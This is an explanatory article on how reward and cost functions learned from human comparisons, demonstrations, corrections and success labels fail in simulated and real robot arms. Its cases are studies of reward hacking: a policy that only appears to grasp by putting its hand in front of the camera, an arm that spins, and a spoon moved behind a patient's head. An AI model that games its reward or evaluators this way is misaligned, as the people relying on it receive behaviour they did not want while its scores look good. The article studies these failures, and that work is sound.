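# How reward and cost functions learned from human feedback fail in robotics and navigation

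## How a robot learns a reward or cost function from people

Reward learning gives a robot a goal. Engineers collect judgments, demonstrations or corrections from people, fit a scoring function to them, then have a computer search for the behaviour that scores highest. The method suits tasks where people recognise good behaviour but struggle to write a formula for it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples.

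A reward or cost function fitted to people's judgements can agree with them on nearly every pair of behaviours they judged, and the robot that optimises it can still do something none of them wanted. Researchers have documented this mostly in simulation, with robot arms, walking machines and robots that plan routes.

### The parts of the problem

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) uses a simulated task in which a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to the mouth of a person who cannot eat unaided. The state describes the arm and its surroundings at a given moment: the joint angles, the positions of the spoon and the person's head, and the food still on the spoon. The policy is the rule the robot uses to choose its next action from the current state. One run of the policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of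 states and actions from start to finish.

A reward function assigns a number to each state and action, and a trajectory's score is the sum of those numbers. A cost function is a reward function with the sign reversed, so lower is better. Navigation research often uses cost functions. A feature is a quantity the reward function can take as input, such as the distance from a spoon to a person's mouth.

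The true reward scores behaviour as people intend. For the feeding arm, it is a formula that penalises distance from the mouth and large movements. It also accounts for how much food reaches the mouth, how much lands on the floor, and things a patient would mind, such as food hitting the body or the arm pressing on it. The learned reward is the function that a computer fits to human feedback, without access to the true reward, and then optimises.

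Most of these studies turn a reward into behaviour with reinforcement learning, which repeatedly runs the policy, adds up the reward and adjusts the policy to raise the total. The feeding experiments run this process for a million steps. Other robots plan instead, computing the trajectory with the highest score before they move. Both methods optimise the reward they are given, whether or not it matches what the designer meant. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) warn that optimisation can exploit a hand-written reward in undesirable ways, and present learning from demonstrations as an alternative that is sometimes easier or safer. But a robot still has to optimise a learned reward with the same kind of search.

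### Weighted sums and neural networks

The older form of learned reward is a weighted sum of named features:

R(trajectory) = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

Each feature here is a total over the whole trajectory. For the feeding arm, the features might be distance to the mouth, food spilled and force on the face, and learning means finding a weight for each. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) still use this form in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, and note that the features may come from an engineer, a separate learning step or a language model. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) also uses it, but notes that someone must specify the relevant features before deployment. If nobody listed spilled food, no choice of weights can penalise spilling. Spilled food is then a missing feature, which means the true reward depends on it but the learned reward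 cannot represent it.

Instead of a weighted sum, the reward can be a neural network that takes in the whole state and action and learns how to combine them. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) used such a network to learn from demonstrations. Tien and colleagues used a small one, with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. For the feeding task, its input was 40 numbers, only 19 of which enter the true reward. The other 21, including the joint angles and the orientation of the head, are distractor features, which have no bearing on the true reward but may correlate with it in the data, and the network can still use them.

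The network also has to learn features that an engineer would have defined by hand, such as the distance from the spoon to the mouth. Its input contains only the signed difference between spoon and mouth along each of three axes, so it must learn from examples that a large difference in either direction is bad. In the feeding experiments it learned something else, and the arm moved behind the patient's head.

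A weighted sum can contain distractors as well, but only those that someone put on the list.

### Learning from comparisons

The best-studied procedure starts with pairs of behaviours to show people. Christiano and colleagues took one- to two-second clips from the robot's attempts during training. Tien and colleagues took a policy that already did a feeding task well and replaced anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones, producing behaviours that ranged from competent feeding to flailing.

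In a preference comparison, a person watches two clips and says which is better. In the 2017 experiments, people could also call the clips equally good or say that they could not compare them, and the researchers dropped the pairs that people could not compare. Contractors took three to five seconds per answer on average, and 700 answers per task were enough to come close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks.

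Next comes the fit. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to derive scores from paired comparisons. Write R(A) and R(B) for the learned reward summed over clips A and B. The predicted probability that the person chooses A is

P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

Suppose the sums are 2 and 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) is about 2.72, so the predicted probability that the person chooses A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73.

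The fitting program compares this prediction with the actual answer using the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If the person chose A, the loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31. If the person chose B, it is −ln 0.27, about 1.31. The program adds up the losses over all comparisons and adjusts the weights, or the network, to reduce the total.

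The formula uses only the difference between the two sums, so sums of 102 and 101 also give 0.73. The data therefore cannot determine the overall level of the reward, and Christiano and colleagues normalized theirs to an average of zero before using it. To allow for careless answers, they also assumed that the person picks at random one time in ten, which lowers the 0.73 to about 0.71 and keeps a single mistake from dominating the fit.

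Researchers test the learned reward on comparisons they held back from training. Test accuracy is the share of these comparisons that the reward orders the same way the teacher did. This check is limited because the held-back pairs usually come from the same pool of behaviour as the training pairs. If that pool contains no examples of a spoon behind a person's head, the reward could score 98% and researchers would still not know what value it gives that position.

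The last step is to optimise a policy on the learned reward. People stop giving feedback, at least for a while, and the learned reward scores whatever states the policy reaches. Some of these states lie outside the feedback data's coverage, the range of states and behaviours on which people gave feedback. The difference between the states in the data and the states the optimised policy visits is called distribution shift. Optimisation tends to produce this shift because it favours high scores, and if the learned reward is too high in states nobody judged, it steers the policy towards them.

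### Demonstrations, corrections and success labels

People can also show the robot what to do. In behaviour cloning, the robot copies the demonstrator's actions directly. In inverse reinforcement learning, it infers a reward that explains the demonstrations. Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that must cross a city quickly. A cloned policy repeats the expert's right turn at one junction and may fail at a junction the expert never visited. A learned reward might capture the expert's preference for roads with higher speed limits, which the robot could apply anywhere.

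Many rewards fit the same demonstrations. A reward of zero everywhere fits all of them, since it makes every behaviour equally good. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives the standard solution to this ambiguity. It assumes that the probability of a trajectory is proportional to exp(R), where R is a weighted sum of features. Better trajectories are therefore exponentially more likely, but imperfect ones still occur. Among all the distributions that match the demonstrators' average features, this one adds no further preferences between trajectories.

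The fitting procedure compares the average features of the demonstrations with those of the trajectories the current weights predict. If people keep the spoon level more often than the predicted trajectories do, the procedure raises the weight on a level spoon. It stops when the averages match.

Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, using 22 features for road types, speeds, lanes and turns. On 7,403 held-out trips, the predicted route shared 79% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72% for a model that chose the fastest road. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the listed features, a learner that matches the demonstrators' averages is also guaranteed to get as much reward as they did, even when its weights are wrong. The guarantee doesn't cover unlisted features, and it doesn't extend to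 new terrain, where the robot has to rely on the weights themselves.

Demonstrations can leave those weights poorly determined. Merker and colleagues describe a person who demonstrates carrying a cup past a laptop, sometimes close to it and sometimes not. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have been busy keeping the cup upright. The demonstrations fit both explanations equally well.

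Corrections are a smaller unit of teaching. In Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, a robot arm carries a coffee mug too high above a table and a person pushes it down. The program bends the planned trajectory smoothly towards the push, then compares features before and after:

new weights = old weights + α × (features of the corrected path − features of the planned path)

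α sets the step size. With α at 0.1, a push that raises "closeness to the table" by 3 over the path adds 0.3 to that feature's weight, and the arm replans at once. But the same push may also tilt the mug, and the rule then changes the weight on tilt too, which the person didn't intend. Losey and colleagues tested a second rule that updates only the feature the person most likely meant to correct. The problem remained in 2025, when *QuickLAP*, which learns linear weights from physical corrections and language together, listed noisy physical input among the limits of using corrections alone.

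Success labels are cruder and now common on real robots. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a person steers the robot by remote control and clicks a button when it completes the task. Camera images from those moments are labeled 1 and all others 0, and an image classifier trained on these labels becomes the reward. *PAKT* (2026) uses the same method for assembly tasks such as inserting a peg, giving a reward of 1 when the classifier's output exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise. Under this rule, an image that the classifier wrongly scores above 0.85 earns the same reward as a fully inserted peg. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) had already warned that reinforcement learning quickly exploits any flaw in such a classifier.

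Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that much of this feedback can be modeled as a person picking from a set of options, with an exponentially higher chance of picking one with higher reward. The options are two clips in a comparison, every trajectory the person could have shown in a demonstration, and every push they could have given in a correction. The Bradley-Terry formula is the two-option case. Jeon and colleagues point out that the larger sets are not observed, so a designer who assumes the wrong set may infer a worse reward, for instance by treating a path as rejected when the person could not physically have demonstrated it.

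### Feedback once or throughout training

In some experiments, such as those of Tien and colleagues, the teacher (a person or a program standing in for one) gives all the feedback before the policy starts to train. In others, feedback and training alternate. The policy trains for a while, the teacher compares clips of what it now does, the learning algorithm refits the reward, and training resumes. Christiano and colleagues ran these steps in parallel. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for learning from comparisons, uses the alternating loop as its standard set-up.

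Whether people give feedback once or throughout training matters because of distribution shift. Suppose the feeding arm discovers that holding a spoon behind the head gets a high learned reward. If feedback was collected only once, nobody ever judges that behaviour and the error remains. Feedback throughout training lets the teacher mark down clips of the behaviour, but only if they come up for comparison and the teacher notices what is wrong in a second or two of video.

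Continuing feedback also takes more work than a fixed dataset, because someone has to be available for as long as training lasts. The reward keeps changing while the policy learns from it, which can make training unstable. Other researchers can also reuse a fixed dataset.

Success classifiers can be updated automatically during training. *SERL* (2024), a software suite for training real robots, includes a method that labels every state the policy visits as a failure, adds it to the classifier's training data, and refits the classifier after each round. This is meant to catch states the classifier mistakes for successes before the policy learns to keep returning to them.

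### Synthetic teachers

Most of the experiments use no people while the reward is being learned. Instead, a program called a synthetic teacher adds up the true reward over each of two clips and labels the one with the higher total as the winner. Because these labels are free and instant, Tien and colleagues could compare every pair among 324 trajectories, for 52,326 labels. They could then measure exactly how much true reward the final policy earned. With a real person, there is no formula for the true reward, so researchers can only judge the policy by watching the robot. A perfect synthetic teacher also rules out bad answers as the cause if the policy still fails.

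A synthetic teacher is less realistic than a person because it uses the simulator's exact numbers, whereas a person watches a short video and can get tired or change their mind. Christiano and colleagues tested both kinds of teacher on simulated robots and found that human feedback was between half as efficient as synthetic feedback and equally efficient. But human feedback worked better on one task, a four-legged walker, apparently because people were instructed to favour a robot that stood upright. Each result with real people came from a single training run, so the comparison is rough.

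Lee and colleagues tried to make the synthetic teacher more like a person by building faults into it. One version gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, another puts more weight on the end of a clip than the beginning, and a third skips pairs in which neither clip shows much of the desired behaviour. The two learning methods they tested coped with skipping but often did poorly when some answers were wrong. These faults are simple, and real people also depart from the Bradley-Terry model in less random ways.

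### Telling a bad reward from a failed search

A robot trained on a learned reward can behave badly for two reasons. The reward may favour the bad behaviour, or the reward may be fine but reinforcement learning, which is unreliable, may have failed to find a policy that scores well on it.

Tien and colleagues test whether a bad policy is due to the learned reward or the policy search. They train a second policy directly on the true reward to get a good policy for comparison, then score both policies with the learned reward. If the bad policy scores higher, the learned reward is at fault, not the search. They use the term reward misidentification for cases where a learned reward has high test accuracy but a policy that optimises it earns low true reward.

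Their results for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, show both kinds of failure. With 780 comparisons, the learned reward gave 1,608 points to the policy trained on it and 1,101 to the good policy. The true reward gave them 1,627 and 3,447, so the learned reward ranked them in the wrong order. With 52,326 comparisons, the trained policy did even worse on the true reward, earning 1,237, but the learned reward now ranked the two correctly, with 191 points for the trained policy and 816 for the good one. Training had failed to find a policy that scored far higher on the learned reward. Tien and colleagues expected longer and better-tuned training to fix this case. They attributed the larger dataset's success to the simplicity of the task, since the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network receives as an input.

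A learned reward is wrong if it scores a bad policy above a good one. Scoring the good policy higher shows only that the reward ranks that pair correctly. A more powerful search might still find a third behaviour that scores higher than both on the learned reward but is worse than either on the true one.

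## Failures reported in passing during training

Tien and colleagues set out to find faulty rewards and had a true reward to check against. Most of the older reports, which date mainly from 2017 to 2019, come from researchers who were demonstrating a method that worked and mentioned in passing that a robot had behaved in an unwanted way. These reports are brief, but some involve real robot arms.

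### The hand in front of the camera

OpenAI's blog post *Learning from human preferences* (2017) announced the work of Christiano and colleagues, a collaboration with DeepMind. It describes a simulated robot that people were teaching to grasp objects by comparing pairs of video clips. The robot placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

Evaluators gave wrong answers because a hand in front of an object can look nearly the same in a flat picture as a hand closed around it. Clips of the false grasp could therefore win comparisons. The learned reward then favoured that position, and reinforcement learning trained the policy to adopt it. OpenAI wrote of policies that "trick the evaluators", but this requires no intention to deceive, because training raises whatever score people's answers produce.

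More answers of the same kind would probably not have helped. The system kept asking for comparisons as the robot improved, but evaluators looking at the same view had no reason to answer differently. The learned reward could even have reached perfect test accuracy, since the held-out answers would contain the same mistake. The researchers instead added thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth. According to OpenAI, this fixed that problem.

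The method otherwise worked well. With 700 human answers per task, it came close to ordinary reinforcement learning. With 1,400 synthetic answers, it did slightly better than training on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to reward. Christiano and colleagues taught Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do repeated backflips with 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and it produced a less elegant flip.

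But in the benchmark tasks, people could see what mattered. The standard versions penalise large torques, the turning forces at the robot's joints. Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty from the true reward because viewers cannot see torque. In a balancing task where the pendulum could leave the screen, they told contractors to prefer a visible upright pendulum to one that was off screen. The close match with the true reward therefore holds for goals that are visible on video, which did not include grasping as seen from that camera.

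### Comparisons from early training only

Christiano and colleagues also ran ablations, removing parts of their method one at a time to find out what each contributed. In one version, they gathered comparisons only at the beginning of training. The results were poor, and the paper reports that maximising a reward learned this way can lead to "bizarre behavior". Human mistakes in judging clips were not the cause, because a synthetic teacher supplied the answers, 700 for each simulated robot and about 5,500 for each Atari game.

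In Pong, a video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. This led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of hits.

They blame distribution shift, which means that a reward fitted to early clips captures only part of the true reward. In Pong, an untrained paddle misses most balls and rarely wins a point, so the reward learned from early clips probably reflects the penalty for losing points much better than the benefit of scoring them.

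The data caused this failure, and collecting new data during training fixed it. In the full method, a quarter of the comparisons for the robot tasks come from the untrained policy. The rest come from the policy's current behavior as it trains, at a rate that falls by half over the first two million time steps but never reaches zero. Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback generally has to alternate with training. Later researchers examined the same weakness by freezing a finished reward and training a new policy on it.

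### Images that a classifier mistakes for success

A reward from a success classifier can fail even when a person has labeled every image correctly, because the policy may reach a state unlike any in the labeled images and the network may give that state a high probability of success.

Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, compared their own method with an ordinary classifier used as the reward. They trained the classifier once, on examples of success and an equal number of states that the robot reached by moving at random. In one task, the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, had to crawl to a point 3 metres away. With the classifier as its reward, it finished an average of 2.71 metres from the goal over five runs when the aim was to be there at every step, and 3.93 metres away, farther than it had started, when the aim was to reach the goal at least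 once.

Random motion is a poor source of failures because it mostly yields a robot twitching near its starting point, and little of the purposeful wrong behaviour that training can produce. Fu and colleagues' method, VICE, takes its failures from the states the policy visits, as *SERL* later did. With VICE, the Ant finished about 0.6 metres from the goal under both aims.

A year later, *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* studied the problem on a real robot arm that saw only camera images. The arm had to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box and slide a book into a gap on a shelf. The researchers supplied 80 images of success for each task. They argue that a fixed classifier is safe only if its examples of failure cover the entire state space, and that no one can collect that many in advance.

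Their remedy was to have a person label a few states. Every 250 or 500 steps, the program picked the state that the classifier rated most likely to be a success and asked the person whether it was one. The researchers found that a common alternative, asking about the states where the classifier is least certain, worked less well. A policy learns to reach states with high scores, so the harmful errors are failures that the classifier confidently rates as successes.

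The paper gives these success rates over ten trials:

| Task | Questions asked | Fixed classifier | Questions only | VICE only | VICE and questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug onto coaster | 25 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Cloth over box | 50 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Book onto shelf | 75 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

The researchers blame the data, which lacked the failures that mattered, rather than the people who labeled it. The improvement from adding questions and visited states supports this explanation. But fooling the classifier may not explain every failure behind each 0%. In a simulated door-opening task from the same paper, policies trained on a fixed classifier failed in nearly every run, and so did policies trained on a correct signal that rewarded only success. A policy can't fool a correct signal, but this one was hard to learn from because a robot that never opens the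 door far enough gets no reward for coming closer. Some of the failures with the fixed classifier may have happened for the same reason.

By 2024 researchers were routinely correcting classifiers. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, which covers tasks such as inserting a memory card into a motherboard, people spent about five minutes steering the robot to collect about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure. Where necessary, they added more images to correct false successes and false failures. The classifiers generally reached more than 95% accuracy, and the policies succeeded almost every time after one to two and a half hours of training.

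A classifier with that accuracy can still reward failed attempts. The 1,200 images correspond to about ten attempts of 120 images each. If a classifier with 95% accuracy spread its errors evenly, it would misjudge six images in every attempt, and one false success is enough to earn the reward. The corrective images probably helped because they target particular mistakes. People also took over the controls when the robot got stuck or went astray, which limited how long it could spend in states the classifier had never seen.

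False successes remain a concern in *EvoHIL* (2026), which updates its classifier while the robot trains. The classifier triggers a reward only if it gives several consecutive images a high score, which filters out isolated errors. The program also labels an attempt as a success in the training data only if a person confirms it. Without that rule, the program could label a failure that scored highly as a success and then learn from it. However, the rule makes the reward err on the low side, because the program records a real success as a failure if nobody confirms it.

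### Sketches of progress

In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) had people at DeepMind watch videos of a robot arm and draw a curve under each video that rose as the arm got closer to finishing the task. One annotator could score hundreds of frames a minute this way.

The annotators agreed on which moments in a video were better but not on how high to draw the curve, so Cabi and colleagues trained the reward network mainly to rank frames. If a sketch placed one frame more than 0.2 above another from the same video, the network had to score it at least 0.1 higher. A second rule required scores above 0.9 for successful frames and below 0.7 for unsuccessful ones.

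The network then scored a large store of old recordings, most of which nobody had sketched. For the task of lifting a green object, people had sketched 894 of about 37,900 episodes. The policy trained on the scored recordings without moving the robot, and the researchers ran it on the real arm only afterwards.

In early rounds the policies often exploited "delusions", Cabi and colleagues' term for high rewards for undesired behaviour. They attribute these to a lack of coverage. In the first round people sketched only demonstrations, and about 85% of the human demonstrations in the collection ended in success, so the network had seen few of the ways a robot can go wrong. As in the Pong experiment, the problem lay in the training data, though here the feedback came from people and the robot was real.

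To fix a delusion, an annotator sketched some of the episodes in which it appeared. The researchers then refitted the reward, trained a new policy and looked for delusions again. They usually repeated this two or three times per task, until they were satisfied with the reward's predictions. With ordinary blocks, the final policies lifted the green one in 80% of trials and stacked it on a red one in 60%. They lifted a cloth in 74%.

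In a separate test, an annotator refined the reward while the policy was training to insert a USB key into a computer. Starting from 100 sketched demonstrations, the annotator added about 65 more sketches over eight hours, and the success rate passed 80%.

This works only if someone can recognise a delusion on video and draw a better curve for it. A false grasp that looks real would get a high curve. Cabi and colleagues also note that sketching suits tasks in which one moment is clearly better than another. Walking, which repeats itself, would be hard to sketch, and so would a task in which speed matters.

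### Rewards that depend on when an episode ends

Some learned rewards fail because of what happens after the last step of a demonstration. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) found this in adversarial imitation learning, where a network called the discriminator learns to tell a demonstrator's steps from the robot's. The discriminator outputs D, the estimated probability that a step came from the demonstrator, and the robot earns more reward for steps with a higher D.

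An episode ends when, for example, the robot finishes the task or falls over. The robot receives no reward after that, which amounts to a reward of zero for every later step. The demonstrations could not correct this zero because the discriminator never received the end state as an input.

One common reward is −log(1 − D), which is never negative. The robot therefore gives up future reward when an episode ends, even if it ends because the robot has succeeded. Kostrikov and colleagues show this with a robot that must go from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal. The demonstrator takes that route directly, but the robot goes back from state 2 to state 1 and then to state 2 again before going to the goal.

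Suppose the discriminator has learned to separate these two paths as well as possible. Using base-10 logarithms, a step from 1 to 2 earns about 0.3, the step to the goal earns 0.477, and the step back earns nothing because the demonstrator never took it. Each later reward counts for 1% less per step, which is a common setting called a discount of 0.99. The totals are

direct path: 0.3 + 0.99 × 0.477 ≈ 0.77

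path with the detour: 0.3 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.3 + 0.97 × 0.477 ≈ 1.06

The detour scores higher although the discriminator has done its job.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) considers an even more favourable case, in which an ideal discriminator gives a fixed reward for the demonstrator's action and zero for any other. If that reward is 1 and the discount is again 0.99, a robot that reaches the goal in ten correct steps earns about 9.6. A robot that takes one correct step, undoes it and repeats this forever earns about 50.

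A reward that is always negative has the opposite effect. With log D, every step lowers the total reward, so a robot that should stay upright scores higher by falling and ending the episode early. A third version, log D − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative, but it tends to be negative at the start of training, when the discriminator easily distinguishes the robot's clumsy steps from the demonstrator's. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents commonly learned to finish the episode early instead of imitating the demonstrator.

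Kostrikov and colleagues also had volunteers in virtual-reality headsets guide a simulated Kuka industrial arm to reach one of three blocks or push one block next to another as quickly as possible. With 600 of these demonstrations and the positive reward, the arm completely failed to learn the behaviour. Once the researchers marked the end of each episode as a separate state and let the discriminator learn a reward for it, the arm quickly learned to imitate the volunteers. The demonstrations were noisy but good enough. The arm had failed because the input left out the end of the episode and the reward formula fixed the sign of every other reward.

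The same bias can make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues gave Hopper a discriminator that had learned nothing and output 0.5 at every step. The robot therefore got the same positive reward for every step it stayed up, and it reached about a third of the expert's score without using any demonstrations. A good result on such a task may have little to do with what the reward learned from people. Christiano and colleagues had guarded against this in 2017 by removing early endings from their robot tasks and replacing them with a penalty that the reward had to learn from comparisons.

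*Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) points out that learning a reward for the end state requires modifying each simulated environment so that it continues after the episode would have ended.

### Frequency and cause

These reports show that robots can earn a high learned reward through behaviour people did not want, and that this has happened on real arms. They give no failure rate. OpenAI describes a single robot, and Cabi and colleagues write that policies "often" exploited delusions but give no count. Fu and colleagues and Kostrikov and colleagues both give averages over repeated runs, but they chose tasks that would show why their own remedies were needed. Other failures may have gone unreported because researchers who saw a strange policy just fixed the reward.

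The causes are also hard to separate. In the first round, the stacking policy picked up the green block and dropped it, and in the third it completed the stack. Between rounds, Cabi and colleagues added sketches, refitted the reward, enlarged the store of recordings and trained a new policy, and any of those changes could have contributed. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to keep the task and the true reward fixed and make one change at a time.

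## Simulated arms trained on thousands of comparisons

Tien and colleagues changed one part of the learning process at a time and measured the reward the optimised robot received. They describe their paper, which first appeared in 2022 and in final form in 2023, as the first systematic study of the problem in learning from comparisons.

### Three tasks and their data

Reacher is a two-link arm that moves in a plane and has to bring its fingertip to a target. Its true reward penalises distance from the target and large torques. The feeding and itch-scratching tasks use a simulator that Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues introduced in *Assistive Gym* (2019). In feeding, small spheres on the spoon stand for food, and the person's head starts at a random angle. In scratching, the robot arm holds a small tool and has to reach a random point on the person's right arm. The robot earns reward for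 getting close to that point, pressing on it with less than 10 newtons and making small scratching motions.

Both assistive tasks also subtract reward for things a person would dislike. For example, spilling food on the person has a weight of 1, and moving the arm fast has a weight of 0.25. An attempt lasts 20 simulated seconds, and the arm takes 200 actions in that time.

The learned reward for each task received a mixture of relevant inputs and distractors:

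| Task | Inputs | Used by the true reward | Distractors | What the optimised arm did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 13 | 5 | 8 | Spun at high speed |
| Feeding | 40 | 19 | 21 | Moved the spoon behind the head, or spilled the food |
| Itch scratching | 42 | 19 | 23 | Kept moving around without scratching the itch |

Tien and colleagues generated trajectories for comparison by replacing 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of a skilled policy's actions with random ones. They built three datasets, with 780 comparisons from 40 trajectories, 7,140 from 120 and 52,326 from 324. They tested each learned reward on 1,770 comparisons among 60 other trajectories.

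The 52,326 answers contain no more information than a single ranking of the 324 trajectories from best to worst, because the synthetic teacher never errs. The test trajectories came from the same mixture of skilled and random actions as the training trajectories, so test accuracy measured only how well the reward could tell more competent attempts from less competent ones.

### Accurate rewards that favoured bad policies

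On Reacher, the learned reward put 96.6% of the test comparisons in the right order. The policy trained on it succeeded in 10% of attempts, while a policy trained on the true reward succeeded in 83%.

In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the policy trained on it higher than the policy trained on the true reward, so the failure came from the learned reward, not the policy search. The synthetic teacher made no mistakes, so labeling errors did not cause the failure either.

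### Why the arm spun

Tien and colleagues used saliency maps to find out what a network had learned. A saliency map shows the gradient of the reward with respect to each input, meaning how much the reward would change if that input rose slightly. The researchers passed an attempt by the optimised policy through the reward network and calculated the gradients at every step.

For Reacher, the gradients for the two joints' angular velocities were slightly positive. They should have been zero, because the true reward does not depend on how fast the joints turn. Once the arm began to spin, the joint velocities varied over a very wide range, so even a small gradient could produce a large reward.

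Suppose a learned reward subtracts 1 for each unit of distance from the target and adds 0.01 for each unit of angular velocity. At a velocity of 5, the bonus is 0.05, so distance still determines nearly every comparison. At a velocity of 100, the bonus is 1 at every step. An arm that spins half a unit away from the target then earns 0.5 per step, while an arm that rests on the target earns 0. The error barely lowers test accuracy because few test trajectories contain such speeds.

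Michaud, Gleave and Russell introduced the method in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) and believed they were the first to apply such tools to rewards instead of policies. One of their experiments used an 11-by-11 grid with a goal block in either the top left or bottom right corner. The true reward was 1 when the agent covered the goal and 0 otherwise. They fitted a network directly to these rewards, which should be easier than learning from comparisons, and its predictions matched them closely.

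The saliency map showed that the network relied almost entirely on the picture after the move, although applying the true rule also requires the picture before the move to locate the goal. Michaud and colleagues suspected that the network had learned a shortcut of outputting 0 if a goal block is visible and 1 if none is. They tested this with pictures made by hand. When they deleted the goal block, the output was close to 1 even though the agent had reached nothing. When they added a second goal block, the output was close to 0 even though the agent had just reached the first.

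Surprisingly, policies trained on that network did almost as well in a grid with two goals as policies trained on the true reward. The network's output was about 0 when the agent covered one goal and slightly negative otherwise, so the agent still did best by reaching a goal. Michaud and colleagues point out that the same reward would fail badly if the grid contained an object that deleted all the goals, because the agent would head for that object.

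A saliency map can show that a reward uses the wrong input, but not how a policy will behave. Explaining the failure in Reacher also required looking at the range of the velocities and at the spinning itself.

### Why the spoon went behind the head

Of the three signed numbers that locate the spoon relative to the mouth, take just the one that runs from front to back, and call it y. It is negative in front of the mouth, zero at the mouth and positive behind it. A correct reward falls with distance in both directions, which is −|y|. A simpler reward is y itself. With distances in metres, the two give:

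| Spoon position (y) | Reward y | Correct reward |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

Suppose every position in the feedback lies in front of the mouth. Both rewards give a total of −0.4 to a clip with the spoon at −0.3 and then −0.1, and −0.6 to a clip with it at −0.3 twice. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the 0.2 difference into a probability of 0.55 that the first clip is preferred. Both rewards therefore have the same loss on this pair and every other pair from this region. More comparisons of this kind cannot separate the two rewards, and both would reach the same test accuracy.

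The two rewards lead to different behaviour when an arm is optimised for them. An arm that holds the spoon at the mouth for 200 steps earns 0 under either reward. One that holds it 0.2 metres behind the mouth earns −40 under the correct reward and 40 under the simpler one. A few correctly judged clips with the spoon behind the head would have exposed the difference. But a skilled policy gains nothing by moving the spoon there, and random actions are unlikely to steer an arm around a person's head.

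The real network had 39 other inputs, so this one-dimensional case simplifies what it learned. Its errors could also involve force. An earlier version of Tien and colleagues' paper, *A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, described arms that moved to make contact with the patient's torso or head. Successful feeding involves a light touch on the mouth, while many failed attempts never touch the person, so contact is correlated with success in the data. A reward that increases with contact anywhere on the body fits most of those comparisons.

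### Adding and removing inputs

Removing distractors eliminated some of the failures. Without joint velocities as input, the Reacher network could not give extra reward based on them.

In the 2022 version of the paper, the researchers modeled the reward as a weighted sum of a few hand-made features that matched the terms of the true reward, and fitted the weights to 2,000 comparisons. The resulting policies succeeded in 99.7% of feeding attempts and 90.7% of scratching attempts. Adding the raw inputs to the hand-made features made the policies worse, even though the learned reward then had strictly more information.

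In Reacher, even the short list left out torque, which the true reward penalises. The policy earned −18.53 on the true reward, where a good score is about −3.75.

A missing feature did far more damage in the feeding task. The simulator's standard input does not include the food particles, so Tien and colleagues compared a reward network that received information about the food with one that did not. The policy succeeded in 97% of attempts with this information and 4% without it. When the information was missing, the arm still brought the spoon close to the mouth, but the food fell off on the way.

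The same policy search worked without the food information when it used the true reward. The arm could learn to keep the spoon steady without information about the food because the true reward dropped whenever food spilled. The learned reward had no input that recorded a spill, so it put more weight on the inputs it did have, including the front-to-back distance from the mouth and a joint angle that has no bearing on the true reward. Tien and colleagues note that a good reward can be built from the available inputs alone, but the network did not learn it from the comparisons.

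The 97% also means that comparisons can produce a good feeding policy. It took complete inputs, perfect answers and plenty of data.

### Scratching needed one more feature

Nothing that had helped with feeding got the arm to scratch the itch. Tien and colleagues added comparisons, enlarged the network, removed distractors, kept the comparison labels free of errors, and supplied every variable that the true reward depends on.

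The true reward counts a scratch only when the tool touches the arm within a certain radius of the target, the contact point has moved more than a minimum distance since the last contact, and the force stays below a limit. The network received the current and previous positions and forces, so it could in principle have learned these conditions. But a network that assigns each input the same value throughout the attempt cannot reward movement only near the target, or force only up to a point.

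The saliency maps suggest that this is roughly what happened. The gradients stayed fairly constant throughout an attempt, even though they should have changed as the tool reached the target. Tien and colleagues suspect that the network learned simple correlations involving a few inputs, which hold throughout the trajectory, and so never learned the rule that combines many inputs.

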